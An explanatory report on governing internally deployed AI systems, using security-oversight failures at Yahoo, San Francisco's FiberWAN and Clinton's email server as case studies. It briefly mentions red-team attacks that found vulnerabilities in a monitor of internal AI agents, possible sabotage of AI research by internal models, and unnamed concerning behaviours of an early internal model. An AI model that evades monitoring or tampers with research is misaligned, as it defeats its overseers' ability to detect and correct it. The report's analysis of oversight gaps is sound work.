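# Governance of internally deployed AI systems outside standard security oversight

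## Internal deployment and ordinary security oversight

Internal deployment means making an AI model or system available for use only inside the company that developed it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any public release. Staff use the new models to write code, run experiments and test other models, and outsiders see very little of this.

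Oversight within the company is a separate problem that long predates AI. Organisations have always had some computer systems that their security staff did not know about, could not access or had no authority over. The governance of internally deployed AI starts with the questions a security department would ask about a payroll server: who knows it exists, who can change or stop it, and how soon the right people find out when something goes wrong.

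### What security oversight consists of

An organisation's security leadership, usually a chief information security officer and the heads of detection and incident response, is accountable for its security. Its members cannot watch everything, so they rely on a few standing routines.

The most basic control is an inventory of the machines, programs and accounts the organisation runs, with a named owner for each. When a supplier announces a flaw in its file-transfer program, the security team can use the inventory to find and patch every server that runs it, but a server that a contractor set up years ago and nobody recorded stays open to attack. Access control limits who can read or change what, so an intern who falls for a fake login page exposes their own files but not the payroll database. Separation of duties prevents any one person from both carrying out and approving a sensitive action.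 A bookkeeper who invents a supplier, for example, still needs a colleague to release the payment.

Change review applies much the same idea to software. A second engineer reads each change before it goes live and can notice, for example, that a tidied-up line now accepts any password. Logging keeps a record of who did what, preferably somewhere the people in the record cannot edit it. If a customer list turns up for sale, investigators can see from the log which account copied it and when, and an employee who knows this is less likely to try. Finally, alerts must reach someone with the authority to act on them. An analyst who sees a server sending out gigabytes at three in the morning should be able to call someone who can order the server off the network. Otherwise the alert may sit in a mailbox all weekend, which adds to the detection time, meaning the time between the start of harmful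 activity and its recognition by the people responsible.

When one security routine fails, others that depend on it fail too. If a machine is missing from the inventory, nobody collects its logs, and if nobody reads the logs, problems recorded in them go unnoticed.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a list for AI developers. It proposes that companies disclose roughly how many employees have access to internal models and at what tiers, what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, whether the company logs interactions, and which channels staff use to report incidents. It also asks how long a model runs without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days), a question that does not arise for ordinary systems such as payroll servers. Its table does not list separation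 of duties as its own item. The paper counts building and reconciling an inventory among the main set-up costs of reporting, which suggests that it does not assume a developer already has a complete list of its internal models.

A routine can be in place and still not work as intended. Charnock and colleagues cite the case of David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In early 2026, he spent three weeks running test attacks on part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents (AI models that use tools and take a series of actions towards a goal). He found several new vulnerabilities.

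### Four ways of falling outside it

A covert system is one whose existence or purpose someone hides from the people responsible for security. It may be missing from the inventory or listed there under a harmless description. In either case, the security team cannot review or defend against what the system really does.

A segregated system is separate from the organisation's normal infrastructure. Security leadership may know about the system but have little visibility into it, because the tools that scan machines and gather logs do not reach it. A single-operator system is on the list and on the network, but one person runs it, or can change it, without a second person's technical review, so that person's mistakes and malicious actions go unchecked.

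An organisation can also formally exempt a system from a control. For example, a research group might persuade management to leave monitoring software off a computing cluster because the software slows the work. The exemption is at least signed and dated, and someone can look it up. But it can easily stay in force after the reason for it is gone, and the manager who signs it may not work in security.

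A single system can have several of these properties. For example, a researcher might keep a private server under a desk, off the company network and unknown to the security team. The server is covert, segregated and run by one person. This combination makes it much harder to find than any one of the properties would, because scanners can't reach it and no one else works on it and might mention it.

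Segregation is easier to justify than the rest, because it is often the right way to protect a secret. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists development environments with no internet connection and tight limits on who can interact with the model among the measures that a highly capable internal model needs. Such a model is an attractive target for theft, and every additional network or person with access to it gives thieves another way in. But segregation also leaves fewer people in a position to notice something wrong. It is therefore sound only where security leadership knows about the system and has replaced the controls that cannot reach it, for instance with a separate log and a second reviewer inside the segregated environment.

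### What counts as internal deployment

The most widely used definition of internal deployment comes from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". The term "system" covers the trained model and the prompts and databases around it. On a natural reading, a company that sells a model with one set of instructions and runs it in-house with another therefore has both a public system and an internally deployed one.

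Researchers disagree about whether "internally deployed" should refer exclusively to models that customers cannot use. Charnock and colleagues argue that for most concerns it makes no difference whether customers can use the same model. They would define internally deployed models as those that perform "privileged tasks", which shape the developer's research, development or infrastructure, and would call models used only in-house "unreleased models". Delaney and colleagues take an intermediate position, counting both unreleased models and in-house versions of public models that have enhanced capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters.

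The choice of definition matters most when staff use the same unmodified product that customers buy to change the company's training code. Charnock and colleagues count that as internal deployment, while Apollo's definition excludes it. Their objection to Apollo's narrower definition has merit, since a bad change to the training code does the same damage whether or not customers can also buy the model. The narrower definition has the advantage of singling out systems that no customer or independent researcher can examine without the company's permission, so nothing can readily replace the company's own oversight of them.

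Kwon and Casper describe how internal AI systems differ from public ones in configuration, access and use. A public model has production safeguards, which are the filters, instructions and reviews that apply when customers use it. A company may remove some of these for internal use and give the model more permissions. Researchers often work with a helpful-only model, which is trained to comply with requests that the public version would refuse. An internal system may also read the company's private code, write experimental code and launch training runs. There is a reasonable case for these differences, since the company controls the environment and the users are employees rather than anonymous members of the public. But Stix and colleagues point out that a company has weaker incentives to make a model safe and reliable when no customer will see it fail.

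A 2025 paper called its own account of internal safeguards speculative because it lacked evidence from inside the companies. Anthropic has since confirmed one part of that account in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the document in which a developer describes a model's capabilities and risks), stating that a helpful-only version with no safeguards existed during training. This does not establish how many employees could use that version.

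Customers reach a model through a metered and logged interface, whereas some employees can alter the system itself. They may be able to change its tools or its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request. Stix and colleagues observe that an employee free to write the system prompt could instruct the model always to act in that employee's own interest. In security terms, one person would be operating the system with no review of changes. Stix and colleagues also note signs that some organisations let staff train their own variants of a base model. These variants are hard to track, and colleagues may reuse them without checking, so the organisation's inventory of models fails too. Limiting a model to selected teams or a few executives reduces careless use, but it leaves fewer people who could object to what the model is used for.

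Finally, internal uses carry higher stakes. A customer's chatbot is largely separated from the developer's infrastructure, whereas a company can apply an internal model to private data on user behaviour, to business strategy and, above all, to the research that produces the next model. Sabotage or tampering during that research may carry over into later systems, and Delaney and colleagues warn that such effects could compound and be hard to detect.

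Training runs and capability evaluations are borderline cases of internal deployment. A training run is the process that produces a model, and in its later stages the model may practise by using tools and attempting tasks. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, often with production safeguards switched off. The company doesn't rely on the model's output for its business in either case, and Kwon and Casper accordingly distinguish deployment from development, in which a tool is "not yet operational". But the model is running, staff have access to it, and if it has tools, it can act on whatever those tools reach. Apollo's wording covers access as well as use, so it arguably includes much of this activity.

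The line between testing and deployment is even less clear in practice, because a model that speeds up research on its successor is in use and under test at the same time. Kwon and Casper describe how such a model may pass from experiment to daily reliance without a clear moment of deployment. In their view, a rule that covers too much burdens legitimate research, while a generous research exemption becomes a loophole. Most of the gaps in current law are of this kind.

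Companies apply controls when a model is about to enter widespread internal use. Before opening Mythos Preview to such use, Anthropic held a 24-hour review, its first of the kind, to gain assurance that the model would not cause damage when it interacted with internal infrastructure. A review at that point does not cover earlier training and testing, which need their own controls.

### How much internal use there is

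Little is publicly known about this, and most of the recent numbers come from Anthropic. The best-documented case is Mythos Preview. Its first early version became available inside the company on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. This is the gap of "at least six weeks" that Delaney and colleagues report. Even after the announcement, Anthropic released the model only to a small number of partners, for cyber defence.

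*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis from the Institute for Security and Technology, highlights Anthropic's admission in its risk documents that the most concerning behaviours emerged only in monitored internal use after the 24-hour review. Nearly all the severe incidents involved early internal versions, so Anthropic's employees and infrastructure were exposed to a worse-behaved model than its partners were.

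The dates for other models are rougher. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for about six months before its launch in 2023. Stix and colleagues add Voice Engine, an OpenAI speech model that was ready in late 2022 and reached the public in early 2024. Delaney and colleagues believe that the internal period has since shortened, and cite three weeks of outside safety testing for GPT-5. But they note in a footnote that three weeks is only how long METR had access before release, and OpenAI may have used the model internally for longer. A shorter internal period is plausible but not well established.

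The amount of work the models do is a separate measure, and it has risen steeply. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that Claude, the company's family of models, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing puts Claude's share of code contributions in September 2026 above 90%. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the prospectus does not define a contribution and that no third party has verified several of the company's operating metrics. The May figure counts lines merged to production. Anthropic's leadership was already estimating 90% or more by a looser count that included scripts and experimental code, so some of the apparent rise may come from a change of measure.

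Other figures suggest that the growth is real. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports, from an amended version of the filing, that the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. In April it overtook the company's monthly personnel costs, excluding stock-based pay. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents worked six times as many hours as employees. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced.

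That strains the review of changes in particular. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. An automated reviewer, itself a Claude model, now reads proposed changes before they can merge. In a retrospective test, it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's public service. This is an improvement, since engineers had missed those bugs, but it is hard to reconcile with separation of duties. When Claude both writes and checks a change, author and reviewer may share the same blind spots, so catching errors depends heavily on how closely the engineer in charge still reads the code.

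## Yahoo's email scanner, hidden from its security team

In the spring of 2015, Yahoo ran a program on its mail servers, approved by top management, that searched customers' incoming email on behalf of the US government. According to former employees, management hid the program from the security team, who found it and mistook it for a break-in. The program is an unusually clear example of a covert system because the people hiding it were the security team's own superiors.

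Nearly everything known about the case comes from anonymous sources. Reuters broke the story on 4 October 2016. Fortune's *Yahoo Has Reportedly Been Spying on Hundreds of Millions of Its Mail* (2016) carries an early version, which cites two former employees and a third person who knew of the events. Reuters soon revised this to three former employees and a fourth person. Alex Stamos, Yahoo's chief information security officer at the time of the scan, declined an interview.

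### From the order to the resignation

Yahoo's lawyers received a classified government directive to search all incoming mail for a set of characters. Reuters later traced the directive to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves intelligence-gathering on foreign powers inside the United States and, with rare exceptions, hears only the government's side. In *Yahoo Email Scanning For U.S. Spy Agency Shows Push to Recast Privacy* (2016), a Reuters report published by Fortune, people familiar with the matter said the search was for a digital signature belonging to one person or a small team working for a foreign government often at odds with the United States.

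Marissa Mayer, Yahoo's chief executive, and other executives decided to comply, partly because they expected to lose in court. In 2007 Yahoo had fought a demand to search specific accounts and lost, but some employees thought it could have won this time. Experts in surveillance law told Reuters that Yahoo could have objected to the breadth of the search and to having to write a special program for it, though other experts thought the court was free to order it.

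Mayer and the general counsel, Ron Bell, then reportedly went to the company's email engineers without involving the security team. The engineers wrote a program that copied matching messages and stored them for remote retrieval.

Yahoo's security staff found the scanner in May 2015, within weeks of its installation. A source told Motherboard, Vice's technology site, that an internal testing team found the program during a routine check. The testers took it for a rootkit, malicious software that hides deep inside a system and gives a hacker control of it. They opened a high-severity ticket, and the warning was passed up to Stamos. When he learned that the company had installed the program on purpose, he went to management.

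According to Reuters' sources, Stamos resigned when he found out that Mayer had authorised the program, and he told his subordinates that she had left him out of a decision that hurt users' security. His public announcement in June mentioned no dispute. He wrote that the industry had a responsibility to build trustworthy products and that this was why he was joining Facebook (quoted in Fortune, 2015).

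Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management professor at Yale, disputes the link. His *Marissa Mayer Is Being Scapegoated for Yahoo’s Cyber Scandals* (2016) argues that Stamos stayed for three or four months until Facebook made him a better offer. That is hard to reconcile with the dates, because a discovery in May and an announcement on 24 June are less than eight weeks apart. But Stamos may have had other reasons to leave. *The Hacking of Yahoo*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, quotes New York Times reporting that Mayer repeatedly clashed with Stamos over security funding. The scanner was probably one cause of his departure, but only he could say how much it mattered.

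### Where the accounts agree and differ

Government officials and former employees agree on the central claim that Yahoo searched incoming mail for a digital signature in 2015 under a secret court order. The officials confirmed this while defending the order, which lends the claim some credibility. They also briefed congressional staff about it, according to the Reuters report in Fortune's *Why a Secret Court Order to Yahoo Will Likely Remain Hidden* (2016).

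Yahoo's own position is less clear. It first told Reuters only that it was a law-abiding company. A day later it called the report misleading and said the scanning "does not exist on our systems". The present tense leaves room for a program that ran in 2015 and then stopped. Fortune's *Yahoo, ACLU Press U.S. to Disclose Secret Surveillance Orders* (2016) reports that the company declined to tell reporters what was misleading or whether the scan had existed earlier. Bell then wrote to James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, on 19 October, asking the government to confirm whether it had issued such an order and to declassify it "if it exists" (Yahoo, 2016). A company under a secrecy order might well write like this, so the wording proves little either way.

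Accounts disagree most sharply about what the engineers built. The New York Times, relying on unnamed government officials, reported that Yahoo had only adapted an existing scanner. CBS News' *Reports of Yahoo-FBI cooperation raise many questions* says that, according to the Times, Yahoo changed its email security program to flag a signature linked to a state-backed terrorist group, stored copies of the matching messages, and made them available to the FBI.

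Fortune's *U.S. Pressed to Disclose Secret Court's Order on Yahoo Email Search* (2016) reports that former employees rejected this, telling Reuters that the child pornography filters examined only images and video, whereas the new program could search text. Many employees could see the spam filters and knew how they worked, but the scanner was attached to the core of the mail servers' operating system, far below the software that sorted mail, which made it hard to find and understand.

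An unnamed former employee gave the same answer in The Intercept's *Ex-Yahoo Employee*, saying the security team would never have noticed a change to the mail filters. The national security blog emptywheel finds this persuasive. Its *More Thoughts on the Yahoo Scan* (2016) reasons that the team would not have suspected hackers unless the program looked like a hacker's tool. It adds that an existing filter may still have done part of the scanning. That combination seems most likely, since it explains the team's alarm without assuming that the officials invented their version.

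Officials and Yahoo's former security staff both had motives to slant their accounts. Officials wanted the search to look routine. Yahoo had disclosed in September 2016 that hackers broke into 500 million accounts in 2014, and the former security staff risked being blamed, so it helped them to say that managers had ignored the security team. Some former employees may also have spoken to more than one of Reuters, Motherboard and The Intercept, in which case the three reports corroborate each other less than they appear to.

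Security researcher Robert Graham, quoted by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, called the whole story "garbage" because its vague details fitted several innocent explanations. Declan McCullagh, a former security journalist, suggested one such explanation, that Yahoo was only scanning for malware using classified signatures from the Department of Homeland Security and was under no court order to search mail for content. This became much less plausible once officials described a court order.

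It remains unclear what happened after the discovery. According to one Reuters report, quoted by emptywheel, security staff disabled the program and it was not reinstalled before Stamos left. According to another, they ended their investigation once they learned that Mayer had approved it. The Intercept's source recalls that some of the team learned the truth only several months after installation, when they could no longer change the program. Emptywheel infers that the scan may have continued, or restarted, until Reuters contacted Yahoo in 2016. Detection took a few weeks, but the program may have run for anywhere from a few weeks to well over a year. Reuters could not establish what data, if any, Yahoo handed over.

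### How hiding the program created risk

Even if every search was lawful, the way Yahoo introduced the program could have harmed its users. The Intercept's source says the program was weak because it was installed "without any security review". A security reviewer would have asked where the copied messages went, who could open them and what an intruder could do with the program. The email engineers knew how to handle mail, but finding ways to abuse a system takes a different skill, and the security team, which had that skill, did not know the program existed.

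Accounts differ on how much mail the resulting flaw could have exposed. Reuters reported that Stamos told his subordinates a programming error could have let hackers reach the stored messages. Those were presumably a small fraction of Yahoo's mail, since the program kept only what matched the signature. The Intercept's source said an outsider who gained control of the program could have read everyone's mail. That is consistent with the design, because the program inspected every incoming message. Neither account comes with published technical evidence, and neither source claims that anyone exploited the flaw. Still, intrusion was a real risk at Yahoo, where hackers had stolen data from 500 million accounts the year before.

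The discovery shows that covert systems look like attacks to the people defending the network. Security staff recognise intrusions partly by looking for things they do not expect, such as unfamiliar code that has access to sensitive data, sits where ordinary software does not belong and has no owner on record. An inventory entry or a call to the responsible engineer would normally clear up a false alarm, but Yahoo's executives had removed both checks to keep the program secret.

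The team then had to decide whether to shut the program down. Doing so might interrupt a court-ordered search if the program was authorised, but leaving it running would expose hundreds of millions of people if it was a hacker's. Treating it as an attack was the right choice given what they knew. But staff who learn that management sometimes installs such programs have a reason to hesitate over the next one, and that delay would help a real intruder.

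The team's complaint also went missing. According to The Intercept's source, security staff normally open an issue and assign it to the team responsible for the component, which has 24 to 48 hours to fix a problem this severe. Here the issue would have gone to the Mail team, who would have had to explain that they had installed the program themselves, and the secret would have come out within days. Instead, the source looked for the issue, could not find it and assumed that someone had deleted it.

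Motherboard's source gives a slightly different account, in which management "closed the issue fast enough" that most of the security team never found out. Someone may have closed the ticket, which usually leaves a record, deleted it, which destroys the record, or restricted access so that most staff could no longer see it. Any of these would have been harmful, because the ticket was also a report of a security hole, which still needed fixing after Stamos learned who had made it. The Intercept's source thought the team had found the program early enough to make it safer.

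The security team had the skill to find the scanner and, by one account, to switch it off, but by then it lacked the authority to stop the program. Its investigation ended when it found that Mayer had approved the scanner. Inside the company, an employee who objected could appeal only to the board.

*surveillance, whistleblowing, and security engineering* (2016), a post by a former member of the security team, describes the position this puts staff in. The writer had been leading a project to add end-to-end encryption to Yahoo Mail, which would have hidden the contents of messages from programs like the one the email engineers were installing at about the same time. The writer sees no single right answer to whether an engineer who finds such a program should quit or stay to prevent another, and is grateful both to colleagues who quit and to those who stayed.

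### Whether the security chief could have known

The strongest defence of Mayer and Bell is that the law may have barred them from telling the security team. A classified order limits who can hear about it, and Bell complained in a letter to Clapper that US laws "severely punish" companies for speaking about national security orders. Sonnenfeld suggests that Stamos may not have known because he lacked a security clearance. McCullagh similarly explained that Yahoo bypassed the whole security team and recruited engineers because it had few cleared employees.

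This defence is weak because email engineers had to write the code. If they had clearances, Yahoo had a way to bring cleared staff into the project, and if they didn't, lacking one was no reason to exclude Stamos. Emptywheel presumes that Stamos had a clearance from discussing cybersecurity with the government. A clearance alone would not have entitled him to know about this order, since someone must also give a cleared person access to the particular secret. According to emptywheel, nobody gave him access because Yahoo never involved his team in its response.

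The order might still have limited how many people could know, or named them. Its text would show whether it did, but officials told Reuters in October 2016 that they were unlikely to release even a declassified version in the foreseeable future. The former employees do not describe a legal bar to telling the security team. Reuters' sources blamed Mayer and Bell for leaving the team out, and Motherboard's source attributed this to naivety, since many people at Yahoo did not realise that the team was good at its job. Yahoo could probably have included a cleared security chief, and it could at least have asked the government for permission.

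To make the program safer, Stamos needed to know that it copied messages, where it put them and who could retrieve them, but not whom the government was looking for. With that information, he could have reviewed the code himself or sought permission for one trusted colleague to do so, and planned what to do when his testers found the program. He would still have had to call off his own staff without telling them why, and Mayer could have overruled his objections. But someone with the right skills would have looked for the flaw before the program ran on customers' mail.

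Leaving the security team out may have made the secret harder to keep. Emptywheel points out that the order did not require employees who had not been told about the program to keep it secret. Yahoo could sue them for breaking a confidentiality agreement, but they did not risk prison. The security team had found the program on its own, and about seventeen months later former employees described it to Reuters.

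## San Francisco's city network and Hillary Clinton's email server

Official records describe two public systems that came to depend on one or two technicians. San Francisco's city network was official and well known, unlike Yahoo's email scanner, which executives kept from their own security team. But for more than a year, only one engineer could administer the network. Two people administered Hillary Clinton's email server for most of her time as Secretary of State. Neither did so for the State Department, whose security bureaus never reviewed the server.

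### How one engineer came to control FiberWAN

In 2005 San Francisco's telecommunications department assigned Terry Childs, its principal network engineer, to build FiberWAN, a fibre-optic network that would carry email, databases and internet access for most of the city government. He had lobbied to do the work himself rather than leave it to Cisco, which made the equipment. The California Court of Appeal's *P. v. Childs* (2013) describes what happened next, based on evidence from a six-month trial.

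At first the network had two administrators, Childs and his assistant, Glacier Ybanez. Both knew the administrative password, which an engineer needed to inspect the network, repair it or connect a new department. All the network engineers could also see the configurations, which tell each device how to handle traffic.

Ybanez then spent many months on another assignment. When he came back in March or April 2007, the passwords were different and the backup configurations were no longer on a server that other engineers could use. Childs refused to give him the new password, fearing that Ybanez would reveal it to management. Ybanez replied that he would if asked, because the codes did not belong to him. (Childs later testified that his supervisor, Herbert Tong, had told him to take FiberWAN off the shared server so that no unskilled person could modify it.)

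Tong found out in May 2007, when a city department had trouble reaching a state database. Childs was away without his phone or laptop, and Ybanez told Tong that he could not get in. Tong understood the danger but decided not to confront Childs. Tong was under pressure to finish the network, and he feared that Childs, who was working hard on it, would slow down in retaliation. He expected to move Childs to another project in six to nine months, and thought a new administrator could use the equipment's password recovery feature if necessary.

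Childs soon removed that fallback. In December 2007 a power cut erased the configurations of a device at the city's Human Services Agency, because Childs had stored them only in memory that is wiped when the power goes off. When the agency's security officer objected, Childs explained that he was trying to stop anyone with physical access from using the recovery feature to obtain the configurations, and offered to disable the feature instead. The security officer and Tong agreed, and Childs then disabled it on the equivalent devices across the city. He also stored the configurations of the network's core devices only in the same kind of memory. Tong had told him not to do this and did not know that he had.

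By February 2008 Tong had changed his mind. He told Childs to give Ybanez access, and then to give Tong himself the passwords. Childs refused both times. Tong asked Cisco for help and told the department's chief operating officer, Richard Robinson, that they had to make a decision about their principal engineer. But according to the court, Robinson did not learn that Childs was the only person with access until after an incident on 20 June, about thirteen months after Tong had discovered it. A new security manager had come to list the network's devices before an office move. Childs had not been told about the visit and reacted so angrily that the manager locked herself in an office.

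### The lockout and the court's ruling

On 9 July 2008 Robinson told Childs he was being reassigned and asked for the passwords. Childs first claimed he no longer had access, then gave passwords that did not work. The department put him on leave, and police arrested him on 12 July.

The network kept running, and more than 65 city departments had no outage. But until 21 July the city couldn't diagnose faults, change or review the configurations, or appoint a new administrator. It put off connecting two more departments. It also postponed a power shutdown planned for 19 July, because losing power might have wiped the configurations. In two padlocked filing cabinets in Childs's laboratory, staff found active devices that could have allowed someone to reach the network from outside, so they also had to worry about what Childs might do.

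The city's staff and consultants did not regain access on their own. The lockout ended after Childs, through his lawyer, gave the passwords and backup configurations to the mayor, Gavin Newsom, on 21 July. The first login attempt failed, and Childs had to supply more information. The city spent $646,000 on consultants to evaluate the network and $220,000 worth of staff time on regaining access. An expert estimated that rebuilding the configurations would have cost $300,000 if the city had never regained access.

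Childs said he was protecting the network from managers who were careless about security and unqualified to run it. He had a point about the 9 July meeting, when Robinson asked him for passwords while other staff and Cisco personnel listened on a speakerphone. Three experts testified that this was unwise, and a defence expert said managers generally should not have administrative access at all. But these objections do not explain why Childs refused Ybanez, a network engineer who had held the password before. Childs had also tried to copyright the city's configurations, and his application put the locations of some network devices in a public file at the Library of Congress.

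A jury convicted him of knowingly, and without permission, disrupting or denying computer services to an authorised user. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison in August 2010 and later ordered him to pay $1,485,791 in restitution. He left prison in 2011, according to Courthouse News Service.

On appeal, Childs argued that the law was aimed at hackers and did not cover an employee with authorised access. The court rejected this on 25 October 2013. It noted that several offences in the same statute require access without permission, but the one Childs was charged with does not. California's legislature had also said, when it narrowed the statute's defence for employees in 1999, that it wanted to close a loophole for disaffected staff who tampered with an employer's data. The offence could therefore apply to an employee who used authorised access to deny service to another lawful user.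 The court accepted that most misuse of a work computer is not a crime, but it thought locking every other administrator out of a city's network was far from routine.

Childs also argued that the network never went down, so he had not denied the city any service. The court held that being unable to administer a network is also a denial of service. It certified its ruling on employees for publication but not this one, which therefore has less value as a precedent. Criminal law was a poor way to recover the network. The arrest did not give the city the password, which Childs chose to hand over nine days later.

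### Dependence without malice

Much of the danger in San Francisco came from depending on one engineer, Childs, whatever his motives. In May 2007 he was simply out of reach. In December the Human Services Agency could not reconnect until he reloaded its configurations, which he did. If he had fallen ill that week, the agency would have had to wait, however loyal he was.

Childs testified that he always carried the backup configurations with him. They were on an encrypted disc, which on 9 July was in the laptop in his backpack. A road accident could have left the city with a working network that nobody could administer, and the next power failure might then have forced engineers to rebuild it from scratch. The network's designers had planned for broken equipment by linking five core routers at three sites, so that traffic could go around a failed one, but the department had no similar arrangement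 for losing its engineer.

Each of Tong's reasons for waiting was sensible at the time. The person an organisation depends on most is often its most productive, and a manager who insists on sharing the work risks delaying it. The danger of waiting was harder to see, since the network ran well for as long as Childs was there. Tong also focused on whether Childs would deliberately harm the network, and believed he would not because it would reflect badly on his skill. That may have been true, but the network was still exposed to an accident or a dispute about who should run it.

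### The server in Chappaqua

Clinton's server was a segregated system from the start. The FBI's *Clinton E-Mail Investigation* (2016) traces it to an Apple computer that Justin Cooper, an aide to Bill Clinton, bought in about 2007 to handle email for the former president's staff. The computer was in the basement of the Clintons' house in Chappaqua, New York, and Cooper was its only administrator. Hillary Clinton began using an account there in January 2009, the month she became Secretary of State.

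In March 2009 Bryan Pagliano, who had been an information technology specialist on Hillary Clinton's 2008 presidential campaign, installed a replacement server. He and Cooper had administrative accounts on it. Pagliano handled maintenance and software upgrades, while Cooper added users and reset passwords. When he built the system, Pagliano believed it was for Bill Clinton's staff.

Clinton told the FBI that she used a personal account and a personal BlackBerry for both official and private email for convenience. Her aide Huma Abedin recalled the State Department advising that its mobile devices could not connect to personal accounts, so Clinton chose a personal device to avoid carrying several. The Department had offered Clinton an official address, but her staff declined it. Abedin suggested one again in November 2010 because Clinton's messages were not reaching colleagues. Clinton agreed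 to a "separate address or device" but did not want to risk her personal email becoming accessible.

Clinton also said that her private address was common knowledge because it appeared on her messages, though some State Department employees told the FBI that they saw only the letter H. Even a visible address did not reveal that there was a server in her house, and most of the employees the FBI interviewed who had emailed her did not know about it.

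The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Office of the Secretary* (May 2016) examined whether Clinton's use of a private email server complied with the Department's rules. Since 2005, the policy had been that staff should do day-to-day work on authorised systems. The Inspector General found no evidence that Clinton had asked for approval, and the officials then in charge of information technology and diplomatic security said their offices would not have given it. Clinton told the FBI that she did not explicitly request permission. She and Pagliano both declined to be interviewed by the Inspector General, so the report relies heavily on emails and other officials' recollections.

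Before Clinton, Secretary of State Colin Powell had also done official business from a personal account, using a laptop in his office between 2001 and 2005. In his case, the Department's chief information officer knew about the arrangement and discussed the security rules with him. Those rules were also less developed then, and the Inspector General judged Clinton against the more detailed guidance of her time.

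### What the Department knew

Pagliano worked in the State Department's technology bureau from May 2009 to February 2013. His two supervisors, the chief information officer and a deputy, wrote and approved his annual evaluations. They told the Inspector General they thought his job was to support mobile computing across the Department. They knew about his campaign work, but not that he was supporting Clinton's email system during working hours, and they questioned whether a full-time government employee could support a private client during those hours. Clinton's lawyer said the family paid him separately for this work.

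Staff in the technology office that served the Secretary and her immediate staff knew more about the server. A memorandum from the office mentioned a server in the basement as early as March 2009. In December 2010, the office worked with Pagliano to fix a problem that kept Clinton's emails from reaching Department addresses, and he looked through her system's logs while they met. Office staff then described the repair in an email to senior officials in the Secretary's office. In October 2012, when Hurricane Sandy disrupted power around New York and the server went down, Pagliano asked the office whether it could help. Staff said they could not because the server was private.

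The Department had plenty of clues, but the people who could order a review had received only fragments of them or none at all. Senior officials, including the under secretary responsible for both security bureaus, said they did not know how much Clinton used a personal account, though many of them sent messages to it.

In late 2010, two members of the Secretary's technology office raised concerns about Clinton's personal email system in separate meetings with the office's director, John Bentel. One, who was worried about preserving federal records, said Bentel replied that Department lawyers had reviewed and approved the system and that the matter was closed. The Inspector General found no evidence of such a review. The other recalled Bentel saying that the office was there to support the Secretary and that staff should never speak of her personal email system again.

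Bentel told the FBI that nobody had raised concerns with him, that he had not discouraged discussion and that he did not know at the time that Clinton used a personal account for official business. This is hard to reconcile with two employees' separate recollections and with his own office's repair work that December. The FBI report states that it does not try to resolve inconsistencies in what witnesses said. If the two employees are right, they took a concern to the head of their office, and he not only left it unaddressed but also told them that the review they wanted had already happened, which was false as far as anyone has established.

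### Suspected attacks and the evidence of intrusion

On 9 January 2011 the adviser to Bill Clinton who helped run the server, evidently Cooper, told the Secretary's deputy chief of staff for operations that he had shut it down because "someone was trying to hack us". He did not believe the attackers had got in. Later that day he reported that there had been another attack and that he had briefly shut the server down again. The next day the deputy told two senior colleagues not to email Hillary Clinton "anything sensitive" and offered to explain in person.

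In May 2011 two aides discussed Clinton's fear that someone was "hacking into her email" after she had received a suspicious link. Hours later a similar link arrived from a senior official's personal account. Department policy required staff to report such incidents to computer security officials. The Inspector General found no evidence that Clinton or her staff had reported any of them.

The people closest to the server noticed the January attack the same day, but there is no sign that the Department's security staff heard about it while Clinton was in office. In March 2011 the head of diplomatic security wrote to Clinton that attempts to break into senior officials' home email accounts had risen sharply since January. His staff were trying to work out who had been affected, but they did not know about the suspected attacks on Clinton's own server.

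The Department responded very differently once its security staff knew about a case. In June 2011 they learned that Scott Gration, the new ambassador to Kenya, had authorised himself and his staff to use commercial email for official work. They arranged to send a computer security officer to Nairobi and told Gration in a July cable that the rules did not allow it. When he continued, the Department began disciplinary proceedings, and he resigned before they finished. Disciplining a Secretary of State would have been much harder, but her security staff could at least have offered her a safer alternative.

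After the Inspector General's report appeared, Clinton's campaign spokesman, Brian Fallon, told reporters that officials had known about her personal email and that there was no evidence of a successful breach, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2016). The Inspector General had not assessed the security of her server, so the report could not establish whether it had been breached. The FBI, which did examine the server, reported in July 2016 that it had found no evidence confirming that hackers had compromised her accounts or devices, but that it could not rule out a compromise of the classified information on her servers.

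One reason was that the FBI could not obtain the original Apple server or any of the 13 mobile devices it identified as possibly used with her private addresses. It did establish that hostile foreign actors had broken into the personal accounts of people she regularly emailed and had obtained messages to and from her. Her servers also held material that should never have been on them, whether or not an attack succeeded. US intelligence agencies determined that 81 email chains contained information that was classified when sent, some of it top secret.

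In *Statement by FBI Director James B. Comey on the Investigation* (2016), James Comey referred the case to the Justice Department on 5 July. He called Clinton's handling of classified information "extremely careless" but not a prosecutable offence, and the Attorney General announced the next day that she would not pursue charges (Mother Jones, *Here Are the FBI’s Files From the Hillary Clinton Email Investigation*, 2016).

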